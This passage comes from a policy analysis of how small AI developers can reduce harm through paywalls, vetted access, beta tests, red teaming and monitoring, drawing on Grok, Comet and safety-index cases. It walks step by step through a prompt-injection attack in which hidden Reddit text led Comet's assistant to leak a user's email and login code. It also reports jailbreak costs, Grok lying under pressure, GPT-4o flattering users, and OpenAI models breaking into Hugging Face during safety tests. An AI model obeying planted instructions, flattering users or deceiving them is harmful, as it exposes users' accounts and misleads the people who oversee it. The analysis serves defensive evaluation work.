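| What the developer does, and how users respond | Harmful images a day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall; all free users stop | 5,000 | 66% |
| Paywall; one free user in 50 subscribes and starts making ten images a day | 6,900 | 52% |
| Paywall; half the free users carry on in an app that is still free | 9,750 | 33% |
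| No paywall; a filter stops half of all harmful images | 7,250 | 50% |
| No paywall; a filter stops 90% of all harmful images | 1,450 | 90% |
| Paywall and the 90% filter; all free users stop | 500 | 97% |

Even a crude filter does better than a paywall with a large loophole. A crude filter might also have caught many of the abusive requests on X. CIR collected about 1,600 requests for abusive images from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated phrases. Its keyword search probably made the requests look more alike than they were, and some users would have reworded blocked requests. But X could have blocked the most common phrases for both subscribers and non-subscribers.

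The result also depends on who pays. If subscribers misuse the tool at twice the rate of other users, a paywall that nobody gets around cuts harm by 49% instead of 66%. If they misuse it at half the rate, perhaps because the company has their card details, it cuts harm by 79%. Either is plausible, because someone determined to harass a former partner has more reason to pay than someone joining in a joke, but may also have more to lose.

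Some users may switch to another company's tool. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity after MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images, shut down and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images in spring 2025. The researchers compared a request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site, with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other boards used to estimate what would have happened without these events. The request board received about 3,300 more posts than the control on average, and 86% of the posts sampled asked for sexual fakes.

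This fits the idea that people who lose one source look for another, but the evidence is weak. The request board stood out most among the ten boards the researchers compared, which gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest the test could produce with ten boards. 4chan had also been offline for much of April. And closing a site is harsher than charging $8, because determined users can pay the fee and stay.

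### What it costs to come back

An $8 monthly subscription deters someone who wants one picture to embarrass a colleague. It deters a heavy user much less, because at ten images a day each image costs less than three cents.

The price matters more if the company bans abusers, because they have to pay again each time they return. CIR argues that requiring billing information for each account makes it much harder to open several accounts or return after a ban. This is probably the best argument for a paywall, but it applies mainly to people who use throwaway accounts. Of the 20 most prolific users in CIR's data, only six had joined X in 2025, and several of the others had older accounts. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures Grok users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The paywall did not affect users like these until X suspended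 them.

Payment was better suited to the problem at Midjourney, a small company that makes an image generator. In March 2023 it ended its free trials, and its founder, David Holz, blamed extraordinary demand and abuse of the trial. The abuse he meant was mostly people opening throwaway accounts to get free images while the company was short of processors. Charging from the first image removed the reason to open such accounts.

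The free trial had never included version 5, the model behind the most convincing fake photographs then spreading online. The people who made those fakes could already have been paying customers, in which case ending the trial would not have stopped them. Many people still connected the decision to end it with the spread of realistic fakes, including some of Donald Trump being arrested.

### Whether a payment identifies anyone

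In December 2025 the European Commission found that X does not know who its "verified" subscribers are, although the label might suggest that it does. It fined X €120 million for the label and two other violations of EU law. Before Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, it confirmed people's identities before giving them a blue checkmark. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X later gave verified status to "anonymous paying subscribers". Human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, which the Commission thought too short to verify anyone's identity meaningfully.

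The finding is about the checkmark, and a subscriber who is anonymous on X may still have paid with a card in their own name. The police could try to get that name from X or the payment company. But Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. CIR notes that X also accepted cryptocurrency, but thinks even this would put off many casual abusers.

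Knowing a paying user's name helps only if the victim notices the image and reports it, X responds, and the police take the case. Some victims told journalists that X had not answered their reports. The abuser may also live in another country. CIR found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most prolific users it studied, and those 16 were spread over at least ten countries. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, accepted that charging might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability" but added that few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction.

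Some of X's existing subscribers made sexualised images in public even though they had given X their payment details before the scandal began. They were still doing so on 9 January, six days after Musk warned of consequences. Traceability evidently did not deter these users by itself, but it might deter more people if X quickly suspended abusers and passed their details to the police.

### Checking customers before they get in

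With vetted access, the developer finds out who a customer is and what they want before letting them use the model, so it can turn away a bad customer without waiting for a victim to complain.

| | Subscriber-only access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer knows at the start | A payment went through | Who the customer is and what they say they want the model for |
| Who can't get in | People who won't or can't pay | Anyone the developer hasn't approved, whatever they offer to pay |
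| What it costs the developer | Very little, and it brings in revenue | Staff time and lost sales |

Anthropic used vetted access in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Access was not open to anyone who could pay. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

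OpenAI also limited access to vetted customers when it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June to about 20 customers approved by the government. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying out attacks and did not cross its risk threshold, the Los Angeles Times reported. The company still saw some reason for caution, because people might combine the model with other tools in ways it had not foreseen. But it did not want this kind of government process to become the normal way to release a model.

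A developer with 20 known customers has a good chance of tracing any misuse to the organisation responsible. It is harder to say how much misuse the limit prevented, because neither case had a comparison group. OpenAI also did not name its customers at the time, so outsiders could not judge how well they had been chosen.

Vetting also shuts out people who would use a model well, and it protects nobody if attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made this objection in June to the government order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

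For a small developer, the main obstacle to checking customers is staff time. One employee could spend a whole day on each of 20 customers and finish within a month. Checking 10,000 subscribers for half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Reviewers working at the speed the Commission found at X would need only about 150 to 220 hours, but would learn very little about each subscriber.

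A small developer can save most of that time by vetting only the customers who want a dangerous function, as Zhipu planned to do for the most sensitive cybersecurity functions of GLM-5.3. This makes sense for hacking skills because security staff need them too. Hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, so the developer can block that function for everyone.

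## Whether a beta test finds dangerous behaviour

A developer can block a dangerous function only if it knows the function exists. Supporters of gradual release expect beta testers to reveal such problems while few people are exposed to them. But if a beta test produces no alarming reports, the chatbot may be safe, or it may be that nobody did the things that make it fail.

### What a clean beta rules out

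Suppose testers have *n* conversations with a chatbot and none of them ends in an incident. If each conversation has the same small chance *p* of going wrong, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no incident at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean result would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives roughly

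*p* = 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, then, 10,000 clean conversations still allow a true rate of 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot later handles 10 million conversations a day, that could mean 3,000 incidents a day. The real figure may be much lower, or zero, but the beta can't show that it is.

| Clean conversations in the beta | Highest rate not ruled out | Incidents a day at 10 million conversations |
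|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

In the earlier example, bad advice about mixing medicines hurt someone in one conversation in a million. With 10,000 testers each having five conversations a day, the developer would need 60 days without a case to rule out a flaw that common with 95% confidence. A two-week beta would miss it about half the time.

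Betas are good at finding frequent faults. By the same rule, a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a beta with 3,000 conversations.

Both calculations overstate what the beta shows, because they assume that conversations are independent and that someone reports every incident. If 200 testers have 50 conversations each, and each tester keeps asking about the same thing, the beta may provide little more evidence than 200 independent conversations. The limit would then rise from 0.03% to 1.5%. And if testers report only one incident in 20, a beta of 10,000 conversations with no reports is compatible with 60,000 incidents a day.

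A longer beta with more testers reduces these problems. It helps much less when testers differ from later users, feedback measures the wrong thing, or the product changes after the test.

### Engineers testing Grok 4.5

On 28 June 2026 Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Ten days later SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) launched the model publicly. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that the wider release came after positive feedback from the beta.

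Usefulness was the only result of the Grok 4.5 beta that Musk described. According to NDTV, he wrote that "Hardcore engineers at Tesla & SpaceX find Grok 4.5 genuinely useful" and that this was what actually mattered. He was contrasting usefulness with benchmark scores, not with safety, and engineers' experience of using a model for real work is probably a better measure of it than a benchmark score.

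The testers were also unusual in that they were adults using a tool at work, in companies run by the man whose product they were testing. Few of them would have discussed suicidal thoughts with it, and an employee who tried to get bomb-making instructions out of it might have had to explain this to a manager. The 3/*n* rule applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, so even a million conversations about rocket software without a dangerous answer would be almost no evidence of how the model answers a distressed 15-year-old.

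This mattered less at first, because the early public users resembled the testers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5 more as a tool for programming and office work than as a consumer chatbot. According to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, it was available on launch day in the company's coding agent, in the coding tool Cursor, and through the API. SpaceXAI planned to add it to the Grok apps and X later.

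The API weakens this defence, since a customer could build the model into a product that anyone can use. Moving to the consumer apps would weaken it further. Ideally SpaceXAI would treat that move as a new stage and recruit testers who resemble the new users, including some who would try to misuse the model.

### Why a dangerous answer can get a good rating

Developers often ask beta users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or to send comments. People use these tools to complain about answers that are wrong, slow or unhelpful, so someone who wanted help with a cyberattack and got it has no reason to report the answer.

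OpenAI had a subtler version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release check for flattery and went ahead because the numbers looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI had far more users and staff than a small developer, so it did not lack data, but the users in the trial were rating the same flattery that made the model unsafe.

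Users can also miss a failure that isn't visible in the answer they receive. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes a test called MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked about the same fact neutrally. Grok 4's answers under pressure contradicted its neutral answers on 43% of the questions. The test deliberately creates situations in which lying is advantageous, so this is not the rate of lies in ordinary use. But a beta user sees only one of the two answers, so even a failure this common in the test could go unreported for months.

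A developer can learn more from logs than from ratings, because logs include the conversations nobody complained about. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and sexual images of children. xAI trained them on artificial examples and data from real use. A beta test could supply the data from real use, but only if its users made some of the requests the filters are meant to stop.

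### Changes made after the test

Grok had been answering the public on X for months when, on 8 July 2025, its account made antisemitic posts in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts therefore did not come from a new, untested chatbot.

Four days later, xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, not the model itself. For about 16 hours, the change had restored outdated instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI found that these instructions could lead Grok to prioritise engaging replies over its other values and to echo extremist views in users' posts. The company removed the instructions and apologised. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and that users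 had manipulated it. The two accounts are consistent, because a chatbot instructed to match the tone of a post is easy to manipulate.

No earlier beta test could have caught this, because the faulty combination of model and instructions did not exist until the night before. A similar case had occurred earlier in 2025, when Grok repeatedly brought up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

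Instructions matter so much because xAI relied on them for safety. The Grok 4 card describes adding explicit instructions as xAI's primary safeguard against deception, political bias and similar tendencies. xAI also found that including its refusal policy in the instructions greatly reduced harmful answers. Developers can improve instructions quickly and with little effort, but they can also undo the safeguard with one careless edit.

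The model can change too. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company tested that model's dangerous abilities on a version from shortly before release, not the final one. The difference was probably small in that case. It was larger between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released five weeks apart. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 compares the two:

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
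|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Same, under a standard set of attacks on the safeguards | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Same, under a public set of attacks called StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

SpaceXAI does not give the number of prompts behind these percentages, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. But the newer model evidently improved in some respects and got worse in others, and a beta user of Grok 4.5 could not have predicted which. Musk said in June that he planned to release models trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. If he does, evidence from any one beta will soon be out of date.

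Developers can deal with this by treating each change as a small release. xAI could have tried Grok's new instructions on 1% of users for an hour, or first tested them on a stored collection of provocative posts. Praise for Hitler is easy to recognise, and on 8 July it was frequent enough that either method would probably have caught it.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported. Access cost $30 a month, or $300 for a more powerful version, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. There was no model card.

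Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had still not published a safety report by 17 July, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he reasonably asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

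The card that answers some of these questions bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. That is the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have appeared in between. It contains much that a customer would have wanted to know in July:

- Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand requests for help with serious crimes, in six languages, and at most about 1% when testers added tricks to get around its safeguards.
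- As an agent, working through tasks with software tools, it carried out 14% of the malicious tasks in one benchmark.
- It answered 60% to 71% of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments correctly, depending on the version. Human experts scored 22%.

xAI concluded that, with its safety training and built-in instructions, Grok 4 posed a low overall risk of misuse. As an additional safeguard, it used filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. The card describes the safeguards and the product as they stood in August, though. It doesn't give the date on which the filters started working, so it can't settle whether the first paying customers used an expert-level virology assistant with those filters or without them.

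A beta test would have been a poor way to discover the virology result, because hardly any ordinary users ask such questions, and any who did would have seen only a good answer.

A beta with a few hundred testers might well have caught two other faults, which came to light after the launch. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" posts and sometimes repeated the name. When they asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it looked up Musk's opinions. xAI adjusted the instructions within days. Both questions are ordinary, the answers were obviously odd, and users had no reason to be embarrassed about reporting them.

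### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

xAI later published its safety results sooner, though not consistently.

| Model | First users outside the company | First published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August, six weeks later |
| Grok 4.20 | By 10 March 2026 | Card dated 7 April, four weeks later |
| Grok 4.5 | Tesla staff by 28 June 2026; the public on 8 July | Card dated 14 July, six days after the public launch |
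| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card dated the same day, with corrections on 17 August |
| Grok 4.7 | Autumn 2026 | A card with safety tests exists, but its date is unclear |
| Grok 4.8 | Some users of Grok Bot, planned for mid-November 2026 | None by 6 December |

The March date for Grok 4.20 comes from AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, and the April date comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

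SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 reports generally good results. The model complied with 0.73% of harmful requests when testers attacked its safeguards, and with none of the requests in a child-safety test. In a hacking test, it complied with 7.8% of requests it should have refused, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI designed and ran that test itself, so the comparison needs some caution.

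The first version of SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) also said that the scores for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry came from a model with its safeguards on. The version revised on 20 July says that the same scores came from a model with its safeguards off. The difference matters because a high score with safeguards on would suggest that users could get at the knowledge, rather than only that the model has it.

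SpaceXAI published its test results for Grok 4.6 on launch day. It had also given outside evaluators a version without safeguards, and they confirmed its findings about the model's hacking ability. The Indian Express' *SpaceXAI unveils Grok 4.6, claims frontier-level performance at lower cost* (2026) reports that the company had broadened its testing before the launch. Five days after the launch, SpaceXAI corrected several scores, including those for self-harm, honesty and hacking requests, so anyone who had already chosen the model because of those scores had relied on wrong figures.

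Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers readers to an official card with safety evaluations, but its own figures are all about capability.

Outside users were again due to try Grok 4.8 first. Musk wrote on 10 November that the model was still in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers. He planned "a soft rollout to Bot users later this week" and would "see how it goes", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) noted that it was unclear which users would qualify. Grok Bot, an agent for jobs such as sales, recruiting and customer support, had opened in August as a beta for people on the company's most expensive plans. Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists these plans, including one at $200 a month.

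At the end of November, the model was still in a reported beta with no benchmark results, according to the consultancy Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) found no official release date or benchmark scores as of 6 December.

Because an agent writes emails and works in other people's systems, it can do harm in ways that a chatbot cannot. "See how it goes" might be a sensible plan if the company had already tested how the agent handles malicious instructions. Bot users had no published results to show whether it had.

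Most of the Grok 4.5 safety results could well predate 8 July, even though the card was late. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it evaluates safety from the first stage of training through to deployment. It is less clear whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, gave xAI an F overall and criticised it for having no procedure that connected its danger thresholds to decisions about release. The index used evidence up to 3 June, and xAI revised its safety framework on 30 June, so this criticism may be out of date. If it still holds, xAI could find a danger in testing and launch the model anyway.

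### What Comet's limited release achieved

Perplexity's browser Comet is better evidence in favour of beta testing. Its built-in AI assistant can read web pages and act for users on sites where they are logged in. Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025, the same day as Grok 4, to subscribers on its $200-a-month Max plan and gradually to people invited from a waitlist. It made Comet free for everyone on 2 October.

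On 25 July, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, told Perplexity about a serious flaw in Comet. Its assistant did not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text on a web page. In Brave's demonstration, an attacker hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user clicked a button to summarise the page, the assistant followed the hidden instructions. Without further input from the user, it looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's open Gmail inbox, and posted the address and code in a reply to the attacker.

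Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be gone on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack.

Because the release was limited, only Max subscribers and invited users were exposed during the 19 days between Brave's report and the apparent fix. If Comet had been free from the start, far more people would have been using a browser that could give attackers access to their accounts. After the apparent fix, Perplexity had another seven weeks before the free release.

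It is much less clear that the limited release helped anyone find the flaw. The report came from security specialists who went looking for it, not from paying subscribers who noticed something strange, and the specialists could have done the same on the first day of a free release. This type of attack, prompt injection, was already well known. Researchers had published AgentDojo, a benchmark for it, in 2024, and xAI used it on Grok 4. Perplexity could have hired people to try such attacks before 9 July.

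The extra time did not solve the underlying problem either. In October 2025, after Comet had become free, Brave described another version of the attack, in which an attacker hides faint text in an image and the assistant reads it from a screenshot. Perplexity did not indicate that it had made the free release conditional on defeating prompt injection. The restriction therefore limited the damage from one version of the flaw, but everyone else still got a browser with a related weakness.

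### Rare, concealed and adversarial failures

Tests before release can find some dangers with far fewer conversations than a beta needs, because the testers choose what to ask. The rate of incidents in ordinary use is

share of conversations with a dangerous request × share of those requests that the model mishandles.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for help with a weapon, and the model gives that help half the time. A beta test of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no such request, and would have a 95% chance of ending without an incident. At 10 million conversations a day, the model would help about 50 people daily. A developer that tested the model with 1,000 such requests before release would see about 500 failures in an afternoon.

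A clean result from that test also puts a much lower limit on the number of incidents. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 1,000 dangerous requests means a failure rate of at most 0.3%. At 100 such requests a day, that is at most about one incident every three days, compared with a limit of 3,000 a day after 10,000 beta conversations without a failure.

This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test ones, but attackers try to write requests that don't. They can also try many times. At Grok 4.5's rate of 0.73%, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 95 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. This is a reason to have skilled people attack the model before release and to continue afterwards, as Brave did with Comet.

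Planned tests have the opposite weakness to betas, because they cover only what somebody thought to include. A tester working from a list of questions about crimes and weapons could easily have left out "What is your surname?"

| Failure | Would a beta find it? | What finds it better |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 repeating "MechaHitler" when asked its surname | Probably within days | Nothing much |
| A harmful error in one conversation in a million | Only a very long beta with many users | Tests on the risky subject, then monitoring |
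| Expert help with dangerous virology | Very unlikely, because the answer looks good | Tests by specialists |
| Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | Unlikely, because the user sees only one answer | Paired questions, as in MASK |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a web page | Only if a tester attacks it | Red teaming |
| A bad change to the instructions | Only if the beta includes the change | Automatic tests before every change |

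A beta also works best for failures that people can report without embarrassment or risk to themselves. An engineer will happily tell a colleague that the chatbot broke some code, but someone who asked it about suicide, or tried to make a sexual image of a neighbour, is much less likely to tell the developer what happened, especially if the developer is also their employer. A small developer that relies on its testers' reports will therefore hear mostly about common, visible faults that are safe to report, and it has to look for rare, concealed and adversarial ones itself before the beta begins.

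## Whether a small team can test and monitor its models

Finding rare or hidden failures takes computing power and people, and a small developer is short of both. It has to run automated tests, have experts attack the model, filter what users do, review what the filters catch and respond when something goes wrong. Automated tests and filters mostly use computing power, while the other three tasks mostly use people, who cost much more.

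### What each task costs

An automated test sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and grades the answers. Suppose a developer has 5,000 prompts and tries each one ten times, because a model's answers vary. A prompt that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten would usually look safe after a single try, but ten tries have a 65% chance of exposing it. If each prompt and its answer take 2,000 tokens, the test uses

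5,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 100 million tokens,

which costs about $600 at $6 per million.

Reading the answers takes the most time. At 30 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take one person more than ten working weeks, so developers usually have another model grade them and ask people to check a sample. If the grading uses as many tokens as the test, the two together cost $1,200. A small developer could afford to run both every week and before every change to the chatbot's instructions.

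Agents are much more expensive to test because they work through long tasks. With 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and two million tokens per attempt, one round would cost $24,000.

A filter checks conversations for signs of dangerous use. Checking a million chats a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost $12,000 a day with a model priced at $6 per million tokens, but $200 a day with a much smaller model priced at ten cents per million. Developers therefore have good reason to use the smaller model.

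People then have to review the chats the filter flags. If it flags 0.1% of a million daily chats, they have 1,000 cases a day. A reviewer who handles 100 cases in an eight-hour shift has just under five minutes for each, so the developer needs ten reviewers on duty every day, which means employing 14 to cover weekends. Most of the flagged chats may be harmless. If 100 of the million chats are dangerous and the filter catches 90 of them, it misses ten, and the other 910 flags are false alarms.

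Incident response requires someone who can change the chatbot or switch it off at any hour. The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were active for about 16 hours. A small developer can't staff a team overnight, but its engineers can take turns being on call.

The company with 60 employees and $40 million in revenue from the earlier legal example could do all this for about $1.5 million a year. The estimate assumes that it hosts a million chats a day, pays specialists $200,000 a year and pays reviewers $25 an hour:

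| Task | What the company buys | Cost per year | Mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | One $1,200 test a week | $62,000 | Computing power |
| Expert red teaming | Two specialists | $400,000 | People |
| Filters | $200 of computing a day | $73,000 | Computing power |
| Human review | Ten shifts a day | $730,000 | People |
| Incident response | One extra engineer, so that staff can share on-call duty | $200,000 | People |

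Staff account for about 90% of the cost of testing and monitoring. The pay rates are guesses, but even if every cost doubled, the total would be less than 8% of the company's revenue.

These tasks require 17 extra people, more than a quarter of the company's present staff, and hiring them may be harder than paying them. Chai, which has about 15 employees and millions of daily users, would need more reviewers than it has employees even if each user had only one chat a day. It could use contractors, as many larger companies do for content moderation, but someone at Chai would still have to train them and decide the difficult cases.

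### What expert testing adds

The cost of red teaming depends on how hard a model is to break. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards meant to stop four leading models from helping with chemical, biological and other catastrophic attacks. It looked for reusable methods, meaning ones that worked on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost less than $300 on Grok 4.5 and on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by the time the cost passed $14,200.

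A developer could therefore find a badly protected model's weaknesses for a few hundred dollars, but would have to spend far more to become confident that a well-protected model had none. These searches were cheap partly because FAR.AI had already collected more than 60 published techniques and built software to combine them.

Expert guidance also made the searches much more productive. On Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 expert-guided attacks (77%) qualified as reusable, compared with 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled ones (6.3%). A developer that used only automatic search would still have found that its safeguards were weak, without learning how weak they were.

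SpaceXAI's own tests had been much more reassuring. According to its model card, published two weeks earlier, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so both results can be correct. But a developer that tests only against a standard set of attacks can get a very low failure rate even if outsiders can break its model for less than $300.

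FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes as built entirely from defences that other developers already run. A small developer could start with those instead of inventing its own.

Some expert tests are beyond a small developer's budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a popular hacking test. The new version would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would need to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. For a test with 20 flaws, this information alone would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the whole safety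 budget in the example above.

### Why outside testers can't fill the gap

A developer without specialists can ask an outside organisation to test its model. But in July 2026, outside testers told Axios that they were struggling to keep up even with the leading American companies. Some now had days to study a model instead of weeks. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days. Larger tests were also using more and more computing power, which made them too expensive for some testers.

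Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they could use it. If the connection accepts 60 requests a minute and four teams share it equally, each team can send 21,600 requests a day. The test of 50,000 prompts described above would then take more than two days, leaving little of a three-day testing period to investigate anything strange. An agent that needs hundreds of requests for one task would reach the cap much sooner.

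Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who complains about a short deadline or publishes an embarrassing result may not get the next model.

A small developer could offer better conditions than this at little cost by giving each tester a separate connection and a few weeks to test, and by agreeing not to look at the tests. Anthropic does something similar. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), its outside evaluators use a setting that prevents the company from storing what they send.

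A small developer may lose sales while it waits for testing. Outside testers may also prefer to spend their limited time on the most capable models, so a small developer can't count on being chosen.

Testing before release may not be early enough for some dangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. For example, the week before the Axios report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the models' safety. A small developer that wants to test a capable agent therefore also has to pay for a secure place to do it.

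### How many people worked on Grok's safety

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The figure comes from internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in February 2026. Vergnolle compares it with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, or about 28 million to 42 million per team member.

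Other employees may have worked on safety without belonging to this team, and X had its own content moderators. But if each user had only one chat a month and a filter flagged 0.1% of those chats, there would be about 2,800 cases a day. Three people reviewing 100 cases each per day would get through about a tenth of the cases and have no time left for testing.

A lack of money doesn't explain why the team is so small. Training Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million in computing power at the rental price used earlier. A hundred safety specialists at $200,000 each would have cost $20 million a year, less than 3% of that amount.

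Besides the shortage of staff, there were gaps in X's risk assessments. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into the social network, and that one report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Adding reviewers would have helped less if the company had not recognised the risk they were meant to look for.

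### Whether richer developers do better

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for threats to humanity's survival, governance, and information sharing. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

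| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Scores rise only loosely with a company's resources, which suggests that lack of money is not the main reason for poor practice. Zhipu and the far larger Alibaba scored almost the same. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, got half Anthropic's score. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions, while it announced $20 billion in new funding and became part of SpaceX. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which fits the internal documents.

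Still, no small developer scored well on the index. Mistral and DeepSeek came last, and the three leaders all have large budgets. These results are consistent with the idea that the best safety work requires money, but that a company with money may not spend it on safety.

Some of the missing practices cost little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy to protect employees who report safety concerns, and four companies, including Alibaba, had no safety framework. None of the nine had run a trial comparing how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without its flagship model. Such trials need many volunteers and careful supervision, which a small developer could fairly say it can't afford, though Google can.

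### What the index may be measuring instead

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because companies that take safety seriously are also more willing to answer questions about it. But the index relies mainly on public information and what companies choose to disclose, so a company that does good safety work without disclosing it will get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

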